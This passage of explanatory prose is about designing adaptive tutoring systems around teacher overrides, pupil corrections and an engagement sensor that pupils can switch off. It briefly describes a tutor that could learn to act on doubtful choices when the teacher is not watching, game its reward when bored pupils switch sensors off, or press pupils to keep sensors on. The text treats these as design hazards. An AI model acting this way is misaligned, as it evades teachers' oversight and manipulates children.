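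Designers also have to decide what the tutor learns when a teacher overrides it. If each override reduces the reward, the tutor may learn to teach better or to make its doubtful choices when the teacher is busy elsewhere. It is safer to leave overridden steps out of the reward and treat the teacher's replacement as an example to imitate. In a field study, a robot that tutored children learned suitable social behaviour from a limited number of demonstrations by a person who guided it during the sessions and remained in control. This shows that the method is practical with children, although suitable behaviour does not necessarily improve learning.

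A pupil who sees "low attention" on the screen may know that the reading is wrong, because the headband has slipped or because staring out of the window was part of working out the answer. The tutor should let the pupil correct the reading, and should store the corrections so that designers can see when the sensor fails, although some pupils will claim to be attentive to avoid a reminder. Pupils are poorer judges of how much they are learning, so their corrections should change the tutor's estimate of their attention but not of their knowledge.

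Pupils must have a real option to switch the engagement sensor off, so the tutor needs a policy that works from their answers alone. If the tutor's reward is the average engagement of pupils whose sensors are on, the reward rises whenever a bored pupil switches theirs off. If a missing reading counts as zero, the tutor can increase its reward by pressing pupils to keep the sensor on. Rewarding the tutor for later test results, whether or not the sensor is on, removes both incentives.

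Giving pupils control can also help learning directly. Clément and colleagues' trial let some children make choices that didn't affect the difficulty of the exercises. With the adaptive tutor, these choices increased motivation and strengthened the benefit for learning. *Personalisation Adaptative de Séquences Pédagogique à l'aide d'Apprentissage Automatique*, a related thesis, also found stronger effects when pupils could choose. With the fixed sequence of exercises, the same choices harmed learning in the trial. Pupils in the trial could not switch off a sensor or override the tutor's teaching decisions, so the effect of those powers on learning remains untested.
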